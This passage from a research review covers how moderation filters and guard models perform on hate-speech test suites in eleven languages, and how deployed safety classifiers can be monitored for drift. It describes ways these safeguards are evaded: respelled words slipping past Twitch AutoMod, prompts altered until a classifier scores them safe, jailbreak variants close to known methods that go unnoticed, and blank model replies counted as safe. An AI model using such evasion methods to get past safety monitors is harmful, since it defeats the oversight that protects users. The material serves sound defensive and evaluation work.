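Every word on the list changed from neutral to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because newspapers rarely printed insults, while many of the online posts came from extremist forums. The list therefore doesn't reliably show when a word became an insult. For example, it includes "swine", which English speakers used as an insult long before 1770.

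The list is more useful for testing whether a filter can tell a word's two senses apart. Franzese and colleagues propose checking how often filters flag harmless uses, such as "snowflake" in a weather report, and whether they detect the insulting ones, but did not test any classifiers. The proposed test would not cover insults that have gained harmless uses, so a filter could pass it and still flag every use of a reclaimed slur.

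## Five moderation systems tested in eleven languages

A filter can judge a message by its form (its words and spelling) or by its function (what the writer is doing with them). "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" have nearly the same form but opposite functions. A filter that has learned from abusive posts to associate the word "immigrants" with harm may flag both. Slang and dialect change a message's form but often not its function, so a filter that judged function well should handle slang and dialect better.

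The two sentences come from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), the test suite on which Perspective did badly with reclaimed slurs. Its 29 tests draw on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests use hateful sentences, and the other 11 use harmless sentences that look similar, such as someone quoting an insult to object to it. Perspective labelled 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It did worst on negation, wrongly flagging 96% of sentences such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

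*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages, with a native speaker writing the sentences for each. The writers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, so the new sentences are more natural but less comparable across languages. A filter may score lower in one language partly because the sentences in that language are harder.

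### The test items and the ranking score

In October 2026, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used both suites to test whether five moderation systems judge function or form. They took two groups of sentences in each language:

- 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, including neutral mentions of a group, objections to hate, negated hate and friendly swearing. The English set also had reclaimed slurs, whose status even members of the targeted groups dispute.
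- 138 to 145 hateful sentences with no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, which convey contempt indirectly.

A filter that judges function should give the hateful sentences higher scores. Sabadin and colleagues measured this with the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If H is the score of the hateful sentence and N the score of the harmless one, then

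AUC = P(H > N) + ½ P(H = N)

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so a filter that ranks sentences well gets a high AUC even if its developers set the threshold badly. A person who answers only "hateful" or "not hateful" gives many pairs of sentences the same score, and AUC then equals balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones left alone. Sabadin and colleagues could therefore compare the systems with the native speakers who had checked the sentences when the suites were built.

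Unlike the sentences about immigrants, the harmless and hateful sentences here are not matched pairs. Many of the harmless ones contain loaded words, while the hateful ones were chosen for having none, so judging by vocabulary tends to give the wrong answer. The test is therefore hard for any filter that relies on words, and probably harder than ordinary moderation, where plenty of hate contains slurs.

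### Comparison with native speakers

The simplest of the five systems was HurtLex, a word list that flags a sentence if it contains a listed offensive word. Another was a toxicity classifier based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa. The other three were guard models: two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists support for 119 languages and dialects. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

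The table gives each system's AUC, or balanced accuracy for the word list and the annotators.

| | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi | Range in the other eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59–0.68 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.77–0.84 |
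| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70–0.96 |

The systems did reliably worse than the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators themselves had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. Sabadin and colleagues describe the French sentences as contested, but experts who reviewed the disagreements across the ten languages for Röttger and colleagues attributed most of them to annotators not following the instructions. On either account, matching the French annotators is weak evidence of accuracy. The English standard, by contrast, is unusually high because the developers of HateCheck had removed the sentences that annotators disagreed about.

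The annotators also had an advantage because they worked from the definition of hate speech that determined the correct labels. The guard models apply broader safety policies, and their developers built them to judge chatbot requests and replies, not social media posts, where someone may quote an insult to object to it without requesting anything. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from using the guard models outside their intended task.

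Other features of the test favoured the systems. HateCheck has been public for years and may have been in their training data. Under the AUC, a system also gets credit for its whole ranking, while an annotator gets only one yes-or-no answer per example. The difference in task probably can't fully explain shortfalls as large as 12 points for the best system in English and at least 27 points for every system in Arabic.

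### English, Arabic and romanised Hindi

The next table shows what happened at the settings Sabadin and colleagues used, as percentages of harmless sentences flagged and hateful sentences missed.

| | English, flagged | English, missed | Arabic, flagged | Arabic, missed | Romanised Hindi, flagged | Romanised Hindi, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 60.7 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
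| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 | 15.0 | 43.4 | 49.7 | 22.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2 | 8.6 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 19.9 | 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 | 0.7 | 69.0 | 15.9 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

In English, the word list flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences (52.7%) than of the hateful ones (39.3%), largely because of words such as "gay" and "black". PolyGuard had the best AUC but flagged more than twice as many harmless sentences as the larger Qwen3Guard. Given its high AUC, a higher threshold might give PolyGuard a better balance between catching hateful sentences and wrongly flagging harmless ones.

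In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged harmless sentences about 15 points less often than the smaller one, but it also caught hateful sentences about 14 points less often. It was more lenient but not much better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones.

The Hindi sentences are in Latin script, as much informal Hindi online is. HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it matched nothing. The toxicity classifier did worse than the guard models in most languages, but on Hindi it had the best AUC of the five systems, 0.64. That is still poor, but it suggests that the script did not make the guard models' near-chance results unavoidable.

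Average AUC across the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. AUC barely changed in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard. A company that chose a model by its average score would see a clear improvement but could miss that users writing in Arabic or romanised Hindi had gained almost nothing.

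The result may depend more on the kind of Arabic in the training data than on the amount. Arabic made up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, compared with 3.0% for German, yet the larger model's AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.78 in German. Qwen3Guard's developers machine-translated material into 15 languages, and translations made up 1.47 million of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples. Translation software usually produces standard written Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari, but the test sentences are in Egyptian Arabic and Latin-script Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues could have tested this explanation by running the models on the same sentences in standard Arabic and Devanagari, but they did not.

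A translated test could easily miss such a problem. Kumar and colleagues report that PolyGuard detects harmful requests with an F1 of 87% on their own 17-language benchmark, but that benchmark consists of machine translations of an English test, and PolyGuard was also trained on translated text.

Hindi and Arabic were already difficult for classifiers before guard models. An XLM-RoBERTa model that Röttger and colleagues trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets also did worst in these two languages, but it flagged too much. It wrongly flagged 60% of positive Hindi sentences about a group, compared with 19% in Italian. The newest models tested are from 2025 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger current models. Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-4o on new Chinese expressions, which is a reason to test some of these larger models on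 the same sentences too.

### Swapping one word on Twitch

An audit of the streaming platform Twitch provides more direct evidence that a filter was responding to the form of comments. Twitch lets streamers filter their chat with a tool called AutoMod. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*) set its hate filters to maximum and sent it more than 107,000 English comments from four existing datasets in private channels. AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments. On the two datasets of indirect hate, it blocked 6% and 7%.

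The researchers then took 110 hateful, slur-free comments that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of each targeted group with a slur. AutoMod blocked all 110. The comments were hateful before and after the swap, so AutoMod should have blocked them both times. The comparison between two groups of HateCheck sentences is weaker evidence that AutoMod relies on slurs, because the groups differ in many ways.

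Shukla and colleagues also tested how often AutoMod blocks harmless text. They picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum, although Twitch's guidelines allow potentially offensive words when the writer's intent is clearly empowering. These figures do not describe ordinary chat, because the phrases were chosen for being sensitive. In the four datasets, AutoMod blocked 16% of the harmless comments.

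A filter that depends on particular words is also easy to evade. When the researchers slightly changed the spelling of 50 sensitive phrases, some kinds of change cut the share AutoMod blocked from 100% to 4%. AutoMod was therefore harshest on people who used sensitive words openly and harmlessly, and much less effective against people who disguised them.

In another test, AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. They conclude that AutoMod doesn't use the surrounding conversation. That is likely, but the added comments were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even a filter that used context might have made the same decisions.

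Moderating live chat requires speed, which may explain some of AutoMod's weakness. But in a comparison, seven language models, some of them small, caught 72% to 86% of hateful comments when given Twitch's guidelines as instructions, while AutoMod caught 24%.

### Why one error rate is not enough

HurtLex flagged no sentences in romanised Hindi, whether harmless or hateful. A report that gave only false positives would therefore rank Hindi speakers as the best treated of the eleven groups, even though HurtLex gave them no protection. The three guard models showed a milder version of this pattern. Each flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed more hateful ones in romanised Hindi than in any other language.

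The same thing can happen in English. On one dataset of indirect hate, AutoMod blocked only 2% of harmless comments, but it also blocked just 7% of the hateful ones. Sabadin and colleagues therefore advise platforms not to assume that nothing harmful is happening in a poorly supported language because a filter flags nothing there.

Miss rates alone are also misleading, because a system can miss very little by flagging almost everything. PolyGuard missed less than 1% of the hateful English sentences, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. The September 2026 benchmark *Safety-Flag* combines about 1,400 English items from seven existing tests. On this benchmark, the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones.

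These tendencies depend partly on the prompt. The models answered by choosing a letter, and when the benchmark's developer swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the main direction of error reversed in 4 of 12 tests, including some with OLMo. A company should therefore measure both error rates with the exact prompt it plans to use.

To choose between models, *Safety-Flag* combines the two rates into a cost. With b, f and m as before (the harmful share of messages, the false positive rate and the miss rate), and λ as the number of false positives that one missed harmful message is worth,

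cost = (1 − b)f + bλm

By this measure, OLMo is the best of the models when harmful content is rare. But if 1% of messages are harmful and λ is 1, OLMo scores about 0.10 per message, where lower is better, and a filter that never flags anything scores 0.01. OLmo would beat that filter only if a missed harmful message counted for more than 21 false positives. The formula is useful only if the company has thought about λ. Otherwise a filter scores well by flagging nothing, as it would if only false positives were reported.

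A single threshold can also spread errors unevenly across languages. The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, but it flagged more harmless Portuguese sentences than French ones. A separate threshold for each language could even this out, but the classifier's AUC would still be close to chance in both.

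*Safety-Flag* reports both error rates but does not break them down by dialect or by the group a message mentions.

### How much of a gap is chance

The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served languages can exaggerate a filter's unfairness. Even if the filter treats every language identically, some test samples will happen to contain more sentences that it gets wrong, and the gap compares the two most extreme samples.

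Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with 100 test cases each and gave every group the same true error rate of 10%. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 9.2 percentage points. A standard approximation gives the same answer. For k equally served groups with n cases each and a true error rate p, the expected gap is about

d × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where d is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of k draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. For ten groups, d is about 3.08. The square root comes to 3 points, and 3.08 × 3 ≈ 9.2.

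| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Testing more languages makes the expected gap larger, so a company that expanded its testing could look less fair even if its filter hadn't changed. Quadrupling the number of cases only halves the expected gap.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend about 200 cases per group to detect one group with a 20% error rate when the others have 10%, and about 800 per group to detect a difference of 5 points. Either sample size gives an 80% chance of detection. The numbers apply separately to false positives and false negatives, so a test of both needs that many harmless cases and that many harmful ones in every language.

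They also recommend reporting the gap that chance would produce. To estimate it, an analyst shuffles the results among the languages many times, recalculates the gap each time, and compares the average with the observed gap. Analysts more commonly compute a bootstrap interval by resampling the cases within each language. In the simulations, "95%" intervals computed this way contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time, and they never contained a true gap of zero.

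The same problem affects comparisons between groups other than languages. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that many common measures of how a model's performance varies between groups overstate the variation, and proposed a corrected estimate. On one real dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after the correction.

Some of Sabadin and colleagues' results pass this test easily. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate between English and romanised Hindi was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance. With Hindi excluded, the gap was 54.9 points, against 20.1 expected. The expected gaps are large because the suites' hateful sentences were generated from only about 20 templates per language, and sentences from the same template tend to be caught or missed together. By the formula above, the roughly 140 sentences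 count as only about 50 independent ones, well short of the recommended 200.

Another of their headline findings, that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers and fails to protect them, is weaker. They base it on PolyGuard flagging more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and missing more hate there than in any language except romanised Hindi. The evidence on missed hate is convincing, but PolyGuard's gap in harmless sentences flagged was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 12.6. PolyGuard flagged far too many harmless sentences in every language, including Arabic, but the test does not establish that it treated Arabic speakers worse in this respect.

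### Whether judging behaviour would be fairer

Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters should identify harmful behaviour, such as threatening someone or isolating them from friends, because people do these things in every language but with different words. They tested five existing systems but did not build or test one that works this way. They also found no public test set of matched cases for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

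They also have a commercial interest in the idea. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises it. They disclosed this, tested none of the company's products, and released their code and results so that others can check them.

The argument is sound but incomplete. An older brother planning a surprise party and an adult grooming a child might use exactly the same words to ask the child to keep their messages secret from a parent, so no list of harmful words could tell the two apart. To do that, a filter would need to know who sent the message and what came before it, so the company would have to analyse more private conversation, most of it innocent.

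A filter also has to interpret a language correctly to recognise what people are doing in it. If it cannot interpret romanised Hindi, it will miss threats as well as insults. Changing the definition of harm would not by itself have raised the guard models' scores in the two languages where they did worst. Sabadin and colleagues accept that under-served languages would still need their own training data, but they want that data to contain examples of harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. To test whether this works, native speakers would need to write matched harmless and harmful conversations in each language.

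## Detecting drift in a deployed classifier

Sabadin and colleagues could count errors because every test sentence came with a correct label, but live messages arrive without labels. If a filter's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, it still returns scores without an error message, and the company may not learn of the problem until someone next labels a sample. Until then, staff can monitor the filter's scores, the model's internal representations of the messages, or the scores of a second classifier. They can use any of these to detect a change, but not to determine its cause.

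Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested methods for detecting drift on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The main method uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how much two sets of numbers differ. The operator first stores the scores of some reference messages from a period when the filter worked well. For any score x, F_ref(x) is the share of reference messages with a score of x or lower, and F_new(x) is the same share for recent messages. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

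D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Suppose that five reference messages score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.70, and five recent ones score 0.12, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80.

| Score x | Reference messages at or below x | Recent messages at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.2 |
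| 0.60 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.0 |

The largest gap, D, is 0.6. Most of it comes from messages that a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag, so the statistic can detect a change before the number of flags changes much. But five messages are far too few to establish drift, because two sets of five scores from identical traffic would give a D of 0.6 or more about 36% of the time.

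### The sliding window and the alarm

Leong compared a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference of the same size. Each new message's score replaced the oldest score in the window. The reference stayed fixed because one that kept updating could shift along with a slow drift and prevent an alarm.

The usual KS significance levels assume a single comparison. The monitor checks after every message, which makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance, so those levels would cause too many false alarms. Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless messages in which nothing changed, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. About 3% of unchanged streams should then cause a false alarm, but the measured rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. The 97th percentile of 50 values depends almost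 entirely on the highest two, so the alarm level is imprecise.

These rates are for streams of only 500 messages. A platform with a million messages a day receives 2,000 such streams, so a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 40 false alarms a day. The platform would have to calibrate the alarm over much longer streams or monitor only a sample of its messages.

### Detection and delay

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), long texts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse), and prompts altered to fool a classifier. With five kinds of prompt, four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 repetitions, there were 800 runs.

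The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs, where it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a parallel stream with no change. It never missed a change, and the other runs failed because it raised an alarm too early or on the unchanged stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 messages after the change. The next table gives the average delay in messages over both window sizes.

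| Kind of prompt | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Altered to fool a classifier | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

DeBERTa's monitor was slowest to detect drift when prompts were altered to fool a classifier, but Llama Guard's was fastest on those prompts. A detection delay measured on one filter, or for one kind of change, may therefore not hold for another.

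These figures don't show how quickly the monitor would detect new slang. The streams switched in a single step from reference messages that were all harmless to messages that were mostly harmful. A working classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so the alarm might have gone off just as fast if their wording had been entirely familiar. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a fall in accuracy.

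The long texts show that harmful content isn't necessary for an alarm either. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, so 200 of the 300 contained only harmless padding. The alarm still came after 25 to 47 messages on average.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

Leong's harmless prompts all came from one collection, whereas real users write about many things. Leong therefore assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general questions, computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran them through DeBERTa. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although no word had changed its meaning. When Leong recalibrated the alarm on the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

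Creative writing caused most of the extra alarms. Before the test, Leong removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa had scored as unsafe, but the scores of the rest still differed enough to set off the monitor. A live service would also receive prompts like the removed ones.

When more people who write African American English join a platform, their posts may look like drift if the reference data contains little of it. Calibrating on representative traffic should prevent many such alarms. But the monitor then treats everything in the reference data as normal, so it won't raise an alarm about a hate group's code words if they were already common when the company collected the data.

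### Changes that affect few messages

Suppose that a share m of recent messages is of a new kind, with score distribution G, and the rest are like the reference. Then F_new = (1 − m)F_ref + mG, and apart from chance variation

D = m × max over x of |G(x) − F_ref(x)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) monitor measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. That gap can't exceed 1 even if every message changes, so if only 4% change, it grows by at most 0.04. In one of Leong's tests with a window of 100, the alarm level was 0.292. In a simulation, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of messages were of the new kind.

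Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. If everyone who posted those tweets switched to new code words overnight, D for all of Twitter would move by at most 0.0029, far too little to notice.

Leong also simulated a method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time instead of looking only at the latest window. It detected a 4% change after about 930 messages. But on mixed traffic, one run gave false alarms in almost every stream and another in only 6.6% of streams. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim for the method on mixed traffic.

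A platform could instead monitor smaller streams, such as each language separately, or only the messages with the highest scores. A change in a small group would then affect a larger share of the monitored messages. But each added monitor makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent monitors, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

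### Comparing embeddings

Two very different messages can get the same score. To catch changes that leave the scores alone, an operator can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents messages internally. Messages that the model treats as similar have embeddings close together. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of them:

MMD² = (average similarity within the recent set) + (average similarity within the reference set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

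The similarity of two embeddings a and b is exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. If messages are as similar across the two sets as within them, MMD² is about 0. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but only 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

In Leong's test, MMD detected the change in all 120 streams at the first opportunity, with false alarm rates from 0% to 10% depending on the classifier. The test was easy because the software examined only windows made up entirely of messages from after the change. High sensitivity also has a drawback here, since an election or a new video game can change what people write about and move the embeddings without making the filter less accurate.

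### Checking with a second classifier

A monitor that tracks only a filter's own scores may miss successful evasion. Leong ran the KS monitor on 22 harmful prompts that someone had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores raised an alarm in only 2 of 40 runs, because most of the scores now looked like those of harmless messages. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of about 0.77, compared with 0.05 for the reference. The monitor on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs, but the difference between the two classifiers' scores was large.

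A company can run a second classifier alongside the deployed one and look for messages on which the two disagree. Leong set the alarm at a level of disagreement that only 5% of ordinary messages would exceed. Of 49 altered messages that DeBERTa scored as safe, the comparison with Llama Guard flagged 37, or 75.5%. It flagged only 12.2% when the alterations were random text of the same length, so strange-looking text alone does not explain the result. Using Text-Moderation as the second classifier instead caught 46 of the 49, and using both caught 48.

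The disagreement check fails when the two models agree. In a separate test, two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, generally gave high scores to 50 harmful prompts, and comparing them flagged only one. This does little damage because the first model had already recognised most of the harm. It would be worse if both models gave low scores, as could happen with a new code word missing from their training data, because neither the scores nor the check would then reveal the harm.

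Two classifiers can also disagree when nobody is evading anything. In Kim and colleagues' audit of image-generator filters, NSFW-T flagged many more harmless prompts than OpenAI's filter. The gap in their flag rates means they disagreed on at least 43.6% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English and at least 15.4% of those in standard American English. Leong suggests blocking or escalating a message when the shift alarm is on, the first classifier's score is low and the second's is high, but an influx of Chicano English speakers might produce the same combination. Blocking these messages automatically could silence a whole community. Sending them to human reviewers is reasonable, and Leong recommends treating disagreement as a reason for review.

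Using a large language model as the second classifier reduces false alarms. GPT-4o-mini flagged 83.7% of the 49 altered messages and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. But if one message in 2,000 were a successful evasion, only about 6% of the messages it flagged would be successful evasions. Its detection rate also fell to 63.3% when the prompts were in Spanish, so it may work least well in the languages where a second classifier would help most.

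The second model can also stop working unnoticed. Leong limited replies to 16 tokens (short pieces of text) for three models that reason before answering. The models used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. Software that treated a blank reply as "safe" would have let every prompt through.

### Predict-Detect

Sethi and Kantardzic designed their detection method, Predict-Detect, around the characteristics of adversarial drift listed in the first section. One is that the drift depends on the deployed classifier, so they let attackers study only one classifier and keep another hidden.

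In their simplest example, each message has two features, with values (1, 1) for legitimate messages and (0, 0) for malicious ones. If the public classifier uses both features, an attacker can discover this by trial and error and submit (1, 1), which looks exactly like a legitimate message. If the public classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker cannot learn from testing it that the second feature matters. A hidden classifier that uses the second feature can then catch a (1, 0) attack.

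The full method ranks the features by how informative they are and divides them between the two models. Only the prediction model decides what happens to messages. The system keeps a running average of how often the detection model disagrees with it:

A_t = λA_(t−1) + (1 − λ)d_t

Here d_t is 1 if the models disagree on message t and 0 if they agree, and λ is slightly below 1, so recent messages count more. An alarm goes off when the average moves more than three standard deviations from its level in the training data. People then label a batch of messages, and the system retrains both models only if the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen.

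Sethi and Kantardzic simulated five successive attacks on each of four datasets. Their method needed labels for 5% or 6% of the data on average, depending on how it divided the features after each attack. Its accuracy was 1.9 or 3.6 percentage points below that of a system that had labels for all the data. In simulations of a single attack, a detector that monitored messages near the classifier's decision boundary missed the attack on all four datasets, because the simulated attackers avoided that region.

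The datasets were phishing websites, mouse movements, handwritten digits and artificial data, not conversation. Labelling 5% of a million daily messages would mean 50,000 labels a day, so a platform would have to label a smaller sample. Language is also harder to divide between two models, because the words in a sentence depend on each other. One model could read the text while the other used information about the account and its connections, but that would bring back the privacy problems of profiling users.

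A more basic problem is that the simulations assume legitimate messages do not change. On a social platform, harmless users react to filters too. When mourners start writing "unalive", their words change but the rest of the conversation stays much the same. A public model that reads the words might then disagree with a hidden one that reads the conversation, just as it would during an attack. At best, more disagreement helps answer the grid's first question, whether people are reacting to the public filter, but not the second, whether their purpose is harmful.

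The confirmation step does apply to language. If the reworded messages are harmless posts that the filter used to flag wrongly, labelling them will show that accuracy has stayed the same or improved, and the system won't treat the change as an attack. Keeping the second model hidden also helps, but only if the company never removes posts based on its scores, since users could learn about the model from those removals.

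### Recognising a new kind of jailbreak

A company that already knows it is under attack may want to know whether the method is new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare incoming attack prompts with examples from every known method. They measure how far a prompt's embedding lies from the centre of each method's examples, then calculate

p = (1 + number of stored examples at least as far from the centre) / (1 + number of stored examples)

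If 4 of 99 stored examples are at least as far out as the new prompt, p is 5/100, or 0.05, and the prompt would be unusual for that method. For each known method, the detector averages −log p over the last ten prompts. It keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best, and raises an alarm if that value stays above a set level for three prompts in a row. A lasting switch from one known method to another should therefore rarely cause an alarm.

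Qian and colleagues held out each of 11 attack methods in turn and treated it as unknown. The detector recognised 45.8% of the new methods, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream recognised 64.8% of them. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. The detectors mostly missed new methods that resembled a known one (the correlation between distance from the nearest known method and detection was 0.98). An attacker who makes small changes to an old method may therefore go unnoticed, although defences against the old method might still work.

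Every prompt in these streams was an attack, so the results do not show whether the detector could tell a new attack from new slang. A platform could adapt the method by storing examples from many harmless communities and looking for messages that fit none of them. It would first have to sort the messages by community, because a batch of ten messages from ten different communities would not fit any one community well.

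### When the model changes and the language does not

Scores can also drift when a company updates its software. Some filters are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal representation of a message as input. When the company replaces the language model, the probe receives different numbers for the same text.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (November 2026) tested 16 real updates of public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with its updated version, and ran the unchanged probe on the same prompts. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, making 18 comparisons. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

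In the worst case, an update of Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, with its AUC falling only from 0.917 to 0.911. This can happen because AUC does not depend on the threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 9% of them, but the ranking does not change.

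A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, lowering the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUC. A company that checked only AUC would have missed both problems.

Shire and Kim also applied a KS test to the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after each update. They ran it on probes at many layers of the models and counted an update as damaging if the false positive rate at least doubled or halved. The test caught 96.6% of the damaging cases but cleared only 54.3% of the others, because many changes in the scores barely changed how many prompts crossed the threshold. Counting how many stored prompts the probe flagged after the update caught 93.6% of the damaging cases and cleared 88.6% of the others.

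When Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. The stored prompts have to be harmless because a threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores. Ten harmful prompts in the set can therefore raise the threshold to the scores that harmful content gets. When they planted ten such prompts, the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

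Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much worse failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, but they simulated the updates by adding noise to the embeddings. The AUC of a toxicity classifier dropped from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, so monitoring average confidence would have given little warning.

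Sahoo and colleagues' own formula for random noise implies that a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length. That would turn the embedding by around 31 degrees, although they describe the noise as tiny, equivalent to a turn of about one degree. The larger turn may be why the damage was so much greater than with Shire and Kim's real updates. Sahoo and colleagues' advice to test the classifier on labelled messages at every model update is still sound, because resetting a threshold can't repair a classifier that can no longer rank messages.

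A change in the system is easier to rule out than the other causes, because an operator can rescore stored messages. If the scores differ from the original ones, something in the system has changed. Otherwise, the change is in the traffic.

### Abstaining until the cause is known

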